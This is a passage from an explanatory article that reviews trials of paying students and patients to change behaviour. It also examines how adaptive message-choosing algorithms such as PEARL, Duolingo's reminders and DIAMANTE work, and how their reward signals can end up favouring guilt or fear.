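The Dallas average combines two groups with different results. Reading scores rose by 0.17 among pupils who took the test in English and fell by 0.12 among pupils in bilingual classes, who took it in Spanish, though that fall could be due to chance. Fryer suspects that paying pupils to read English books interfered with the weakest pupils' Spanish.

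Fryer's 2010 working paper, also called *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement*, concluded that it works to pay pupils for inputs such as reading but not for outputs such as scores. The 2011 article treats this as speculation, because the cities differed in the pupils' ages, the sums paid and much else. The Washington gains are also less certain than they look. A US Department of Education review, the What Works Clearinghouse's *WWC Quick Review of the Report "Financial Incentives and Student Achievement"* (2010), reported no statistically significant effect on test scores there. The 2016 paper finds gains, but the two-year average is just short of statistical significance after accounting for similarities among pupils in the same school.

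The best later evidence comes from *Incentives for Effort or Outputs?* (Hirshleifer, 2021), which tested both approaches in the same setting. In 45 classrooms in Mumbai and Pune, pupils learned maths with an offline version of Khan Academy. Some classes earned rewards for mastering the software's modules, some for their marks on the test at the end of the unit, and some earned nothing. All then took a second test that carried no reward. Rewarding modules raised scores on this second test by 0.58 standard deviations. Rewarding the first test raised them by 0.24, which in most analyses was not clearly different from zero. Pupils with present bias, measured beforehand, gained the most from rewards for modules, as the theory predicts. The effects would probably be smaller on a state exam, since the second test covered only the unit just taught. Still, if Tess's school wants to pay her, finished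 lessons look like a better choice than her year-end score.

Paying pupils to learn one subject risks lowering their scores in others, as Fryer and colleagues found in Houston. Fifth graders there earned $2 for each maths objective they mastered using practice software. Their parents also earned $2 per objective, and their teachers could earn bonuses. The pupils mastered far more objectives and their maths scores rose by 0.08, but their science and social studies scores fell. Two years after the payments stopped, pupils who had started out strong in maths were still 0.33 ahead of similar unpaid pupils. Those who had started out weak had gained nothing in maths and were 0.13 behind in reading, though the reading estimate was of borderline statistical significance. Fryer and colleagues think pupils shifted effort between subjects. Tess is behind in maths and practises on software, so she resembles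 the pupils who lost out. Her school should check her reading as well as her maths.

Results for older students are modest at best. *Effects of performance-based financial incentives on higher education students* (Lintner, 2024) pooled 18 randomised trials with 20,286 students and found that payments increased the credits they earned but improved their grades only marginally. In the field experiment in *Performance Incentives in Education* (2025), paying university students for specific grades made them do worse. The harm was greatest among weaker students given high goals, and letting students pick their own goals only partly prevented it. IZA World of Labor's *When paying students to stay in school falls short* reports that paying disadvantaged teenagers to stay in school raised enrolment slightly but did not improve their qualifications or job prospects.

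### Pill bottles, cholesterol and blood sugar

Payment can get patients to open a pill bottle. Barankay, Reese and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Patient Financial Incentives on Statin Adherence and Lipid Control*, enrolled 805 people who had high cholesterol and often missed their statins, the tablets that lower it. Everyone got an electronic pill bottle, a daily reminder, and up to $200 for completing the study's steps. Three of the four groups could also earn money for six months:

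- One group entered a lottery each day they opened the bottle, with a 1 percent chance of $100 and an 18 percent chance of $10, worth $2.80 on average.
- Another entered the same lottery, but the prizes were halved for anyone who waited for the reminder.
- The third entered a lottery worth half as much, and also started each month with $45, of which they lost $1.50 for every missed day.

The paid groups opened their pill bottles on 84 to 87 percent of days, compared with 69 percent in the unpaid group. Yet after a year cholesterol had fallen by about the same amount in all four groups, by 34 milligrams per decilitre without payment and by 32 to 37 with it. The groups' cholesterol did not differ at six months either, when the payments had just ended, so the result at one year is probably not explained by habits that faded after the money stopped.

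Part of the explanation may be that doctors had recently found these patients' high cholesterol and were already treating it more intensively. Unusually high readings also tend to fall on their own. Eligible patients who never joined the trial improved by a similar amount, which suggests that there was less room for payment to help.

Once opening the bottle earned patients money, it may also have become a worse measure of whether they took their tablets. Unpaid patients could use an ordinary pillbox without losing money, while paid patients had a reason to open the bottle whether or not they swallowed a tablet. At any given level of measured adherence, cholesterol fell by 6 milligrams more in the unpaid group. That fits this explanation, though Barankay and colleagues also suggest that paid patients may have neglected their diet or exercise.

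*Effect of Financial Incentives for Process, Outcomes, or Both* (Reese, Barankay and colleagues, 2021), a second trial by much the same team, randomly assigned 764 patients to earn money for opening their pill bottles, for lowering their cholesterol, for both or for neither. Patients paid for lowering their cholesterol got $126 for each quarter in which they met a target. They opened their bottles on 70 percent of days, no more often than unpaid patients, while those paid only to open them did so on 83 percent. Neither group's cholesterol fell significantly more than the unpaid group's. Paying for lower cholesterol did at least let patients choose between tablets, diet and exercise without losing money for a missed day.

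The wider evidence is mostly disappointing too. Fanaroff and colleagues list several trials that combined electronic pill bottles with methods from behavioural economics, none of which improved heart disease outcomes or risk factors. Highton and colleagues cite a review of 22 studies of payments for taking diabetes medicine, in which the pooled effect was statistically significant but perhaps too small to matter. Smoking is the main exception. *Vaping cessation interventions* cites a review of 33 studies with 21,600 participants, which found high-certainty evidence that payments help people quit long term. Researchers can test whether people have stopped smoking, which is the actual goal, so people are less able to earn the money without getting the benefit.

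Victor's insurer might look at a trial from Hong Kong. Lai, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of behavioural economics-based financial incentives and social feedback on glycaemic control*, enrolled 99 adults diagnosed with type 2 diabetes within the past year. Participants in two of the three groups each started with HK$1,000 (about $128) and lost HK$40 for each week they missed a personal step target. One of these two groups also heard how many other participants had met their targets, and each member chose a supporter who received reports on their progress.

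After six months, people given money alone walked 1,283 more steps a day than the control group, and people given money and social feedback walked 1,545 more. Three months after the payments ended, the differences had shrunk to 236 and 308 steps, and neither was statistically significant. Blood sugar did not differ significantly at either point. The trial had fewer than the 261 participants the researchers wanted, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. Many participants also had little to gain, because they averaged more than 10,000 steps a day at the start and no target went above 10,000. The control group got no targets or weekly messages, so the money may not account for all the extra steps.

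### Whether payment weakens people's own reasons

Psychologists have long worried that payment can be harmful as well as ineffective. In a typical experiment, people do something enjoyable, such as solving puzzles, and only some of them get a reward. The experimenter then leaves them free to do as they like and records how long they continue the activity. In 1999 Deci, Ryan and Richard Koestner pooled 128 experiments on this question. Expecting a tangible reward reduced the free time people later spent on the activity by 0.40 standard deviations when the reward was for taking part, 0.36 when it was for finishing and 0.28 when it was for doing well. Praise increased that time by 0.33 standard deviations. Tangible rewards tended to do more harm to children than to college students.

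Judy Cameron and David Pierce had drawn a different conclusion from 96 experiments in 1994. They found that rewards did no general harm, except when people expected a tangible reward simply for doing a task. Their further meta-analysis with Katherine Banko in 2001 found that rewards made people more willing to do dull tasks later. On interesting tasks, tangible rewards did harm if people expected them and they depended only loosely on performance. The two sides still disagree about rewards for doing well, but they agree that promising people a prize just for doing what they already enjoy is risky.

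Much therefore depends on whether the person already has an interest that payment could weaken. Patients rarely have such an interest in taking statins, but a second grader may love reading, and paying $2 a book could weaken that. Fryer surveyed pupils' interest and enjoyment and found almost no difference between schools where pupils were paid and schools where they weren't. This is only mildly reassuring, because many pupils in New York and Chicago did not return the survey, and payments that hardly changed what pupils did were unlikely to change how they felt about it.

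Whether the reward feels controlling also matters. Wagner and Riener offered pupils non-cash rewards for a test. In the more academic schools, rewards chosen by the researchers weakened intrinsic motivation, but letting pupils choose their own reduced the harm. A school that wants to reward Tess should therefore let her help choose the reward.

If Victor goes back to his old habits when the payments end, their effect has faded, but that alone is not damage. As in BE ACTIVE, damage would show up as walking less than the control group afterwards, and neither paid group in Hong Kong did. Vitzthum and colleagues reviewed six studies of workplace schemes. Four found more exercise during the payments, and results afterwards were mixed.

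Finkelstein, Chow and Gandhi (2024), in *Are cash incentives always king?*, asked participants directly about their enjoyment of exercise. They paid 310 adults in Singapore up to 50 Singapore dollars a month for reaching a step target, either in cash or as a refund for treats such as massages. Over four months, enjoyment rose in both groups, by 0.34 and 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. However, the study had no unpaid group, and participants were already walking nearly 12,000 steps a day and had paid a fee to join, so they might have come to enjoy exercise more anyway.

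For most patients, the more likely problem is that the effect fades. The risk of lasting damage is more serious for pupils, who are still finding out what they like.

### Objections to paying, and some replies

Poor people may feel unable to refuse payment. The trial protocol *mHealth Incentivized Adherence Plus Patient Navigation (MIAPP)* offers hospital patients $15 for each daily video of themselves taking buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, up to $450 in a month. A patient with no income might find that very hard to turn down. But an offer can be tempting without being an undue inducement, and refusing to pay poor people does not make them freer.

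Poorer patients may also benefit the most from payment. In Reese and colleagues' trial, patients earning under $50,000 a year lowered their cholesterol by 42 to 44 milligrams per deciliter if they were paid for results or for both results and taking their medicine, against 28 if they were unpaid. This was one of several subgroup comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, excluding poorer patients for their own protection would deny payment to the people it helps most.

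Others object to paying people for what they ought to do anyway. Connecticut Public (2025) raised this objection in a radio interview with Jonathan Johnson, who had helped run a study that gave high school students $50 a week. He said that he had shared the concern, but that the trial had found "small amounts of money create big impacts". KVIA reports that the paid students were only slightly more likely to come to school. Showing that payment works doesn't answer a moral objection to it, because bribes can also work and still be wrong.

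A better reply is that people often fail to do what they owe themselves, and most see nothing wrong with promising themselves a treat after a run. The objection is stronger when money replaces an explanation. A pupil who knows only that a maths objective is worth $2 still doesn't know why she might want to learn it.

Payment can also be unfair to people who already comply. The statin trials recruited patients who were missing doses, so a neighbour who had taken his tablets every day for ten years could not have joined unless he started missing them. Clinics for smokers don't raise this problem because non-smokers have no use for them, whereas the neighbour would be glad of $500. Paying everyone avoids the unfairness but spends much of the budget on things people would have done for nothing. That may be worth it in a school, where pupils tell each other what they are paid and the sums are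 small.

The objection about trust is harder to answer. In the buprenorphine protocol, the staff member who hands over the cash is also the patient's navigator, who helps coordinate treatment, so a patient who has missed a dose must admit it to the person who pays for doses. Paying doctors creates a different problem. *Learnings from Implementation Strategies to Improve Lipid Management* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier trial with 1,503 patients. Cholesterol fell significantly more than without payment only when doctors and patients shared the incentive, and the extra fall was 8.5 milligrams. A shared incentive gives them the same goal, but a patient could reasonably wonder whether his doctor raised the dose for his heart or for the bonus. He should at least know that the bonus exists. For payments to patients, it would be safer if someone outside the treatment handled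 the money, so that patients could tell a nurse about a missed dose without losing money.

### When software sets each person's price

All the payments described so far followed the same rules for everyone in a group. Software could instead look for the smallest payment that would get each person to comply. A contextual bandit algorithm would offer different amounts, record who complied, and then lower the offer for people who would comply for less and raise it for those who didn't comply.

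Suppose an insurer has 100 patients. Forty take their tablets without payment, 30 would do so for $10 a month, 20 would need $30, and 10 would not take them for any sum. If the insurer offers everyone $30, 90 patients comply and it pays $2,700 a month. If it pays each patient only what that patient needs, the same 90 comply and it pays $900 (30 × $10 + 20 × $30). The $1,800 it saves could pay for a pharmacist's time, which might help the 10 who refuse.

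But the savings come from paying patients less. Under a uniform offer, the 30 who would accept $10 would have received $20 more each, and the 40 who were already taking their tablets would have received $30 each. Poorer patients may well accept the least, because $10 means more to them. The software could then pay them less for taking the same tablet because they need the money more, even without data on their income.

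High payments are a problem too. Victor might turn down $10 because he is afraid of low blood sugar. A nurse would ask why, but software that only looks for a payment he will accept would offer $20 and then $30, until his need for money outweighed his fear. It would put the most pressure on the patients with the strongest reasons to refuse.

Such a scheme would also depend on secrecy. If Victor knew that skipping tablets raised his next offer, he would have a reason to skip them, and so would the 40 patients who now take theirs without payment. An insurer that explained the rule honestly would therefore undermine it, so personal pricing fits poorly with the requirement that a scheme work in the open.

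No deployed tutor or health coach is publicly known to search for each user's lowest price in this way, though a company would have little reason to advertise it. But Cotton, Hickman and colleagues, in *Productivity Versus Motivation in Adolescent Human Capital Production*, have already used a field experiment to estimate how motivated each student is and how efficiently they turn study time into learning. They were studying how adolescents learn, but a tutoring company could use similar estimates to set pay.

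Existing schemes more often personalise the target. Linnemayr, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GOALS for Adherence with Low-cost Incentives (GOALS)*, tested this with 630 people aged 15 to 30 who were taking HIV medicine in Uganda. One group helped set their own interim targets and a second group all had the same high target. Both earned small amounts of phone credit for meeting their targets. In the first year, adherence was 5.9 percentage points higher than with usual care in the first group and 6.0 points higher in the second. Giving patients a say did not improve average adherence, but it did not appear to reduce it either, and nobody had to accept less money for the same achievement.

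An insurer that still wants to vary the payments could publish their range and the rule for setting them, and keep signs of financial hardship or distress out of the calculation. It could also have someone call a patient who turns down the first offer to ask why before the software makes a second.

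## Algorithms that choose which nudge to send and when

Several tutoring and health coaching services already use software to choose each user's message, though not necessarily each user's payment. The software is usually a contextual bandit, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A Duolingo blog post about the company's reminders explains the idea with a gambler who tries many slot machines, tracks how often each one pays, and gradually spends more of her tokens on the better ones. A contextual bandit does the same with messages, but also uses information about the person and the day, because a message that gets one patient walking on a Monday may do nothing for another on a Saturday.

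### A day in the PEARL trial

*A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which Google tested such an algorithm on American users of its Fitbit step counters. In reinforcement learning, software learns from a reward signal through trial and error. Suppose Victor had taken part.

Just after midnight, the software gathers its data on him, which engineers call the state. This includes his age, education and answers to a 20-question survey about what keeps him from exercising. It also includes his steps in the month before the trial and over the past week, the messages he got that week, and any thumbs-up or thumbs-down he gave them.

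The algorithm then chooses one of twelve actions, each combining one of six message themes with a sending time of 6 a.m. or 3 p.m. The themes are ability, perceived benefit, planning, prioritisation, social opportunity and physical opportunity (such as nearby stairs or pavements). The software then picks a message from the chosen theme at random. Behavioural scientists wrote about 20 messages for each theme and approved about ten more that a language model had written.

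For each of the twelve actions, a statistical model predicts how much Victor will walk over the next 24 hours. Suppose it predicts the most walking after an afternoon message about planning. The software chooses that message 80 percent of the time, or 70 percent when several versions of the model disagree about which action is best. Otherwise, it picks one of the twelve actions at random. At the 80 percent setting, the afternoon planning message therefore has an 81.7 percent chance of being chosen (80 percent plus a twelfth of the remaining 20), and each of the other actions has a 1.7 percent chance.

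The random picks are called exploration. Without them, the algorithm might never again send a message that did badly in its first week through bad luck. Random picks also let researchers estimate the effect of each kind of message, which is the idea behind micro-randomised trials.

PEARL's reward signal is the relative change in a person's steps over the 24 hours after a message, compared with their usual count for the same kind of day. If Victor usually takes 5,000 steps in the 24 hours after three o'clock on a weekday and this time takes 5,500, the signal is 500 divided by 5,000, or 0.10. If the algorithm used raw steps instead, a message would score higher simply because it went to someone who already walks a lot.

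The software adds Victor's result to everyone else's and updates the predictions. It gives extra weight to results from actions it rarely chooses, a technique called importance sampling. A result from an action that had a 1.7 percent chance of being chosen counts as 60 observations, while one from an action that had an 81.7 percent chance counts as 1.2. Without this weighting, the actions chosen most often would dominate the record.

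The algorithm has to pool everyone's results because one person's steps vary so much from day to day. Suppose Victor's daily count has a standard deviation of 2,500 steps, and one message gets him to walk 200 steps more than another. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference from his data alone, the software would have to send him each message about 2,450 times. At one message a day, that would take more than 13 years, and the trial lasted 60 days. PEARL therefore personalized its messages mainly by using data on how similar people had responded. People's earlier step counts, weight and age influenced its predictions most. Few users would guess that their weight affected which message they got.

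### What the trial found

Lee and colleagues randomly assigned 13,463 people to four groups. The control group got no messages, and the other three got one a day from the same library. In the random group, the theme and time of each message were random. In the fixed group, people got more messages about the barriers they had reported in the survey, usually at the time of day they preferred. In the adaptive group, the bandit chose the theme and time. The table shows how much more one group's daily steps rose than another's.

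| Comparison | After one month | After two months | Corrected p-value at two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive and control | +296 | +210 | not a primary comparison |
| Adaptive and random | +218 | +147 | 0.195 |
| Adaptive and fixed | +238 | +135 | 0.195 |
| Random and control | +78 | +63 | 0.602 |
| Fixed and random | −20 | +12 | 0.883 |

At one month the adaptive group was clearly ahead of the others. At two months its lead over the control group had shrunk to 210 steps, or about two minutes of walking. The standard error implies a 95 percent interval from about 46 to 374 steps.

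The trial's formal tests covered the changes at two months in the last four rows of the table. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The comparison between the adaptive and control groups, which looks best, was not one of the four.

Random messages hardly changed how much people walked, so if the adaptive group's gain is real, most of it came from choosing messages well. Rules based on a survey did no better than random selection. The fixed group got the most messages about physical opportunity, which users liked least. Their comments suggest this was because the messages often assumed that they had pavements or stairs nearby.

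Only 7,711 people, or 57 percent of those randomised, entered the analysis. (The preprint gives 68 percent, which does not match its own numbers.) Some of the exclusions are harmless. For example, the researchers removed people who had said when they joined that they walked less than 8,000 steps a day but whose Fitbits later showed otherwise. But the analysis also excluded people who withdrew or who recorded at least 500 steps on fewer than seven days in either month. A user who took her Fitbit off because she was tired of the messages would therefore be missing from the results. The analysis includes 59 percent of the adaptive group and 55 percent of the control group, so the groups may no longer be quite comparable.

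The remaining participants were 86 percent women and 42 years old on average, so the trial provides little evidence about how men like Victor would respond. How active the participants were before the trial is also uncertain. The preprint's text gives an average of 5,618 steps a day, but a table gives about 7,200 for every group, with a standard deviation of about 3,000. With that spread, many people would be above the limit of 8,000, so the table probably includes people whom the researchers excluded from the main analysis. The four groups look similar on either set of figures, so the discrepancy affects the description of the participants more than the comparison between groups.

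The *Journal of Medical Internet Research* accepted the paper in August 2026. In the accepted abstract, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) give the same step counts and conclude that the adaptive approach "outperformed static behavioral rules". That is true of the first month. They identify the change at two months as the primary outcome but omit that the primary comparisons were not statistically significant, which they reported in the preprint.

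### Duolingo's reminders

Duolingo's notification algorithm is older than PEARL and much bigger, handling millions of reminders a day. Staff write the messages and test each one on a small number of learners before adding it to the pool. The software used to pick from the pool at random. To replace random selection, engineers analysed about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days and found two problems that an ordinary bandit algorithm can't handle.

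An ordinary bandit algorithm finds the best message and keeps sending it, but learners respond less to a message they have just seen. Duolingo's algorithm therefore lowers a message's score after sending it, then lets the score recover along the same forgetting curve that the company uses to schedule vocabulary reviews. As an invented example, suppose a fresh message gets 10 percent of learners to do a lesson and the alternatives get 9 percent. If the score drops by 4 percentage points after each use and the penalty halves every five days, the message is back up to 8 percent after five days and level with the alternatives after ten. The software would therefore send other messages for ten days before repeating it.

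The second problem was that some messages suit only some learners. A reminder about a streak wager, a bet on keeping one's streak going, makes sense only to someone who has placed one, and such people practise a lot anyway. Suppose 60 percent of them do a lesson after the wager reminder, but 62 percent would have done one after a general reminder. The wager reminder is slightly less effective for them, yet it looks far better if only 20 percent of all learners do a lesson after the general reminder. Duolingo therefore compares each message only with others sent to the same type of learner.

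*Duo, the Push, and the Bandits*, a newsletter article by a machine-learning engineer who uses the app, summarises Duolingo's test of the new algorithm against random selection. Daily users rose by 0.5 percent and retention of new users by about 2 percent. These gains are small partly because years of testing had already removed the weak messages. At Duolingo's present size, half a percent would be about 325,000 people.

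The data on Duolingo's research page record whether each learner "converted within 2 hours", which in practice means doing a lesson. PEARL's reward signal covers a full day, so a message that only moved Victor's walk from the evening to the afternoon would not raise the reward. A two-hour signal would count the same kind of shift as a success. Suppose that 40 of 100 learners will practise tonight whichever reminder they get. An urgent reminder gets 30 of them to do it within two hours, and a relaxed one gets 20. The algorithm will favour the urgent reminder, although neither leads to more practice. Duolingo's algorithm did more than shift lessons around, since daily users and retention both rose in tests, but a short window still favours messages that press people to act quickly.

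PEARL's reward signal is also closer to its users' goal. People who join a walking study want to walk more, and step counts measure that far more directly than completed lessons measure Joan's progress in Spanish.

### What adaptation adds for patients

*The Potential Impact of Intelligent Systems for Mobile Health Self-Management Support*, an early simulation study, estimated that an algorithm could raise medication adherence by 5 to 14 percentage points over existing approaches by learning why each patient missed doses. But the simulation assumed that a text message helps only if it matches the patient's reason, such as forgetfulness or worry about side effects. If a plain reminder helps nearly everyone a little, an algorithm has less to learn about which message to send each patient.

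The pill-bottle trial, REINFORCE, raises that possibility, although its adaptive texts did better than no texts. The algorithm decided separately whether to include each feature in a message, and the software then picked a matching text from a library of 128. Lauffenburger and colleagues later grouped the 29 patients who got texts by how they had responded. Nine took their medicine most reliably after texts that reported their recent record, and four after either those texts or ones that mentioned loved ones. The other 16 did equally well after every kind of message. The groups were small and the analysis was exploratory, but if the result holds, tailoring the kind of message made no difference for more than half of the patients.

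To measure what an algorithm's choices add, a trial must compare them with random picks from the same options. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) reports this comparison from DIAMANTE, a 24-week trial with people who had diabetes and symptoms of depression. Each day the algorithm chose from five options for feedback on the person's steps, four for encouragement and four time slots. The feedback and encouragement options each included sending nothing.

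Unlike PEARL, DIAMANTE used Thompson sampling to explore. The algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for how well each option works. Each day it draws one value at random from every range and picks the option with the highest draw. An option with little data has a wide range, so it is sometimes picked. As evidence builds up, the ranges narrow and the algorithm experiments less.

Over the 24 weeks, daily steps rose by 606 in the adaptive group, 59 in the random group and 136 in a control group that got only a weekly question about mood. The differences between these trends were statistically significant. However, the adaptive group started lowest. In the researchers' model, its average rose from 3,197 to 3,803 steps, while the random group's rose from 3,698 to 3,757, so the two groups ended only 46 steps apart. The difference at the start could easily have been chance, and a group that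 happens to start low will tend to rise without any help. The analysis also included only 168 people, well short of the planned 276, and relied on step counts from phones that people did not always carry.

*Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial with a clearer result. StayWell sent 1,121 adults daily texts for 60 days to improve their mood. The texts asked all three groups to rate their mood from 1 to 9 each day, and gave two of the groups tips based on two forms of talking therapy. An algorithm chose the tips for the adaptive group, using the mood ratings as its reward signal, while the random group got tips chosen at random. Depression scores fell by about a quarter overall, with no significant difference between the groups. The control group, which got no tips, answered 81 percent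 of the mood questions, compared with 74 percent in the adaptive group.

Participants in every group rated their mood, so this trial cannot show whether the ratings help or whether people who join such a study when they feel low tend to recover anyway. Among people with milder depression, the adaptive group improved more than the random group, but the researchers looked for this only after their main comparison had failed.

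StayWell's algorithm probably failed partly because it had too little data. It learned about each person only from that person's own ratings, and it had 60 days to test 21 combinations (six kinds of tip or no tip, in each of three time slots), which is fewer than three days for each. The reward signal may also have been misleading. The mood question came three hours after the tip, so if someone generally feels better at six in the evening than at noon, an algorithm can raise the ratings just by sending tips later in the day.

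The largest of these trials, the Nudge study, used fixed rules. It gave 9,501 patients either usual care or one of three versions of the refill texts, including the one with the scripted chatbot (Ho, Glorioso and colleagues, *Personalized Patient Data and Behavioral Nudges to Improve Adherence*, JAMA, 2025). After 12 months, the four groups had medicine for a similar share of days, according to NIH Collaboratory's *Nudge Pragmatic Trial Finds No Improvement in Adherence to Cardiovascular Medications* (2024). Emergency visits, hospital admissions and deaths did not differ either. An analysis added after the trial found a modest improvement in the first three months, so the texts may have got some patients to the pharmacy sooner without changing what they did for the rest of the year.

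Nudge also shows that a response is easy to misread. *Engagement With Text Messaging Improves Cardiovascular Medication Adherence* (Shore-Plavec, Zucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that 47 percent of texted patients replied, and that they had medicine for 71 percent of the following year, against 56 percent for those who never replied. The difference probably arose because people who answer texts are also more organised about their medicine, or because their phones and lives are more settled. Even patients who replied "STOP" did better than those who never replied, by about 10 percentage points after adjustment for their characteristics, and leaving the programme can hardly have helped them.

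An algorithm can make the same mistake, favouring messages that happen to go to reliable patients, unless it compares similar people or, as PEARL does, compares each person with his own past. Even an algorithm that estimates effects correctly may give less help to people who are struggling, as the one in the smoking study did.

Some evidence suggests that adaptive choice helps, but it is thin. Duolingo's test is the most convincing, but it measured app use. PEARL's advantage over random messages was uncertain by the second month, DIAMANTE's depends on the groups' starting levels, and StayWell found no overall difference. A hospital that wants to send Victor a daily reminder can reasonably start with a plain one at an hour he picks.

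### Nobody decided to frighten him

Suppose Victor's coach can send him either "Your tablets are next to the kettle" or "Think what a stroke would do to your family." Over several months he takes his tablets on 80 percent of days after the first text and 84 percent after the second. The algorithm uses only a code number for each text and the pill bottle's record, so it sends the second text more and more often, until Victor gets it five mornings a week. The writer meant that text as an occasional jolt, and the engineer set the algorithm to maximise adherence. Neither of them knows how often Victor now receives it.

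Nobody decided to use fear on Victor, whereas a cafeteria director who hides the cake has decided to hide it. There is also no record that describes the text as frightening.

The insurer is partly responsible for how its algorithm treated Victor, even if nobody intended to manipulate him. It might argue that this wasn't manipulation, since Sax defines manipulation as intentional, as do Susser and colleagues. But the insurer chose the menu and the reward signal, and could foresee that the algorithm would send a frightening text to the people it frightens. A firm that pays its sales staff entirely on commission and never asks how they sell is partly responsible for the same reason when they bully customers. Anyone who sees the pattern in the logs and leaves the algorithm alone has also made a decision.

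A system that runs for two months and measures something as variable as steps will learn very little about any one person, but it can still learn about groups. DIAMANTE's algorithm used people's depression scores, and REINFORCE's used employment and marital status. Such an algorithm could learn that warnings work on unemployed patients before it had enough data on any one of them. That may be worse in one respect than learning what works on each person, since it would frighten some patients on whom the warnings don't work.

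A commercial app can learn more about an individual who uses it every day for years. *How Duolingo's AI Learns What You Need to Learn*, an IEEE Spectrum article by three people who built the company's software, says the app chooses its wording partly by "what has worked for you in the past". It gives the example of a reminder that reads "Keep Duo Happy!" (Duo is the app's owl mascot). Duolingo's own post about the algorithm supposes that most people have swiped such a reminder away and "probably felt a bit guilty". Deconstructor of Fun, a site that analyses game and app design, shows another reminder, in which a cartoon character calls it "a bummer" to lose a 36-day streak. Duolingo's reminders therefore use both guilt and fear of loss, and an algorithm that learns from lessons completed will learn where each is effective.

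REINFORCE is the only one of these trials to report separate results for frightening messages, which described what can happen to people who don't take their medicine. The algorithm's later shift away from these negative texts is less reassuring than it seems, because patients took 81 percent of their doses on days with a negative text and 76 percent on days with a positive one. They took the largest share of their doses when they got negative texts two days in a row. These are correlations among 29 people, and the algorithm chose who got which text, so the negative texts may not have caused the difference. If they did, a more accurate algorithm would have sent more of them, since the reward signal did not include patients' distress.

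Making someone feel guilty does not always disrespect them. The engineer who wrote about Duolingo's reminders says that one of them makes her feel "super guilty every time". She also thinks that she and the company share a goal, because she forgot much of her Italian when she took a month off. Duolingo's notifications were among the few she kept on. An adult who knows that the reminders are meant to make her feel guilty, laughs about them and could silence them in a few seconds has probably accepted the guilt as part of using the app.

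Tess has accepted no such bargain, and neither have many patients. One DIAMANTE message read "Yesterday, you did not reach your goal." Most people could dismiss that, but everyone in the trial had symptoms of depression, and it may have confirmed some patients' belief that they fail at everything. Patients had given feedback on the texts beforehand, and the algorithm sent this type about as often as random selection would have, so there is no sign that it had learned to exploit anyone. Still, if the message had proved effective, nothing in the algorithm would have stopped it from sending more.

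### A menu somebody has read

The simplest safeguard is to leave unsuitable messages out of the library. An algorithm that picks from a fixed library can't send a patient a text about strokes if the library doesn't contain one. A nurse and a patient representative could read REINFORCE's 128 texts in less than an afternoon. For each text, they could ask whether they would be willing to say it to a patient in person and tell him why they had chosen it for him.

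Reviewers who read messages one at a time can miss problems. Behavioural scientists approved PEARL's messages about stairs and pavements without knowing that some users had neither. A text that is fine once can also be cruel if it is sent six days in a row. Reviewers should therefore label each message by the kind of appeal it makes, such as fear, guilt or family, and limit how often anyone can get each kind. With these labels, the operator could also use a monthly table to check whether, for example, patients with high depression scores were getting twice as many guilt messages as everyone else.

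Another option is to withhold sensitive facts from the algorithm. Without depression scores, it can't use them to target depressed patients with guilt-inducing messages. But it also can't use them to avoid sending those patients such messages, and it may rely on a proxy instead, such as a sudden drop in steps. A better rule is to use sensitive facts only to remove messages from the set a person can receive. For example, a high depression score could rule out "you did not reach your goal", but never make any message more likely.

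Someone also has to read the replies. StayWell's software flagged replies containing words such as "die" or "hurt" and raised 20 alerts. Nineteen were false alarms, including one triggered by the "Die" in "San Diego". The other came from a participant who had answered a cheerful tip with a remark about dying. The researchers had reviewed the tip, and it would have seemed harmless to almost anyone. The lead researcher wrote to check that the participant was safe, and staff passed on crisis numbers.

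### Letting the algorithm send nothing

PEARL's algorithm always had to send something, because all twelve of its actions were messages. DIAMANTE's algorithm could skip messages but rarely did. It skipped the daily feedback on 6 percent of occasions, compared with about 20 percent in the random group, and the encouragement on 9 percent, compared with 24 percent. The extra messages may well have helped people walk, but a reward based on the next day's steps does not measure the irritation that builds up over months.

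Suppose a second daily message gets Victor to walk 50 more steps that day but carries a 0.5 percent chance that he turns off all messages for good. If the first message would add 200 steps a day for the next 200 days, he would lose 40,000 steps by turning messages off. The second message therefore gains 50 steps but loses an average of 200 (0.5 percent of 40,000). An algorithm that counts only that day's steps will send it every time. The simulation study found that reinforcement learning can detect when texts come so often that patients stop responding, but only an algorithm that can send fewer texts can act on this.

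A fixed limit on messages is simpler, and it protects Victor even if he responds well to being pestered. He should be able to lower it himself. Duolingo's rule about repetition doesn't offer the same protection. It holds back a message for a while so that the message will work again, but in the meantime the app can send another that makes the learner feel just as guilty.

### What a thumbs-down should do

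Designers can also let users rate messages and include the ratings in the reward signal. Suppose a guilt message raises Victor's steps by 8 percent and he gives it a thumbs-down 40 percent of the time. A planning message raises them by 6 percent and gets a thumbs-down 5 percent of the time. If each percent increase adds one point and each thumbs-down subtracts 10, the guilt message scores 4 (8 minus 0.4 × 10) and the planning message 5.5, so the algorithm chooses the planning message. If a thumbs-down subtracts only 5 points, the scores are 6 and 5.75, and the algorithm chooses the guilt message. Someone has to decide how to weigh Victor's dislike of a message against extra steps, and it is better to do this openly than to leave the penalty at zero, as most of these systems do.

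PEARL let users rate every message, but the ratings went into the state, where they could help the algorithm predict steps, and not into the reward signal. They were not among the most important predictors. If a message had annoyed people but still got them walking, the algorithm would have been rewarded for sending it again. The trial therefore can't show whether including users' ratings in the reward signal would lead to kinder messages, or how much it would reduce step counts.

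The message ratings and step counts did not obviously conflict. The adaptive group got more messages about ability than the random group, and these were among the best liked. In the final survey, 78 percent of respondents in the adaptive group said they would recommend the messages to friends or relatives starting to get fit, compared with 74 percent in the random group and 71 percent in the fixed group. But only 28 percent of participants answered, and people who disliked the messages were probably less likely to do so. The question was also a weak measure of what people thought of the messages, since 49 percent of respondents in the control group said they would recommend them despite never having received one.

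The comments were more useful than the scores because the researchers learned about the missing pavements from the comments. A school could learn similar things about Tess's reminders by asking her class what they think of them.

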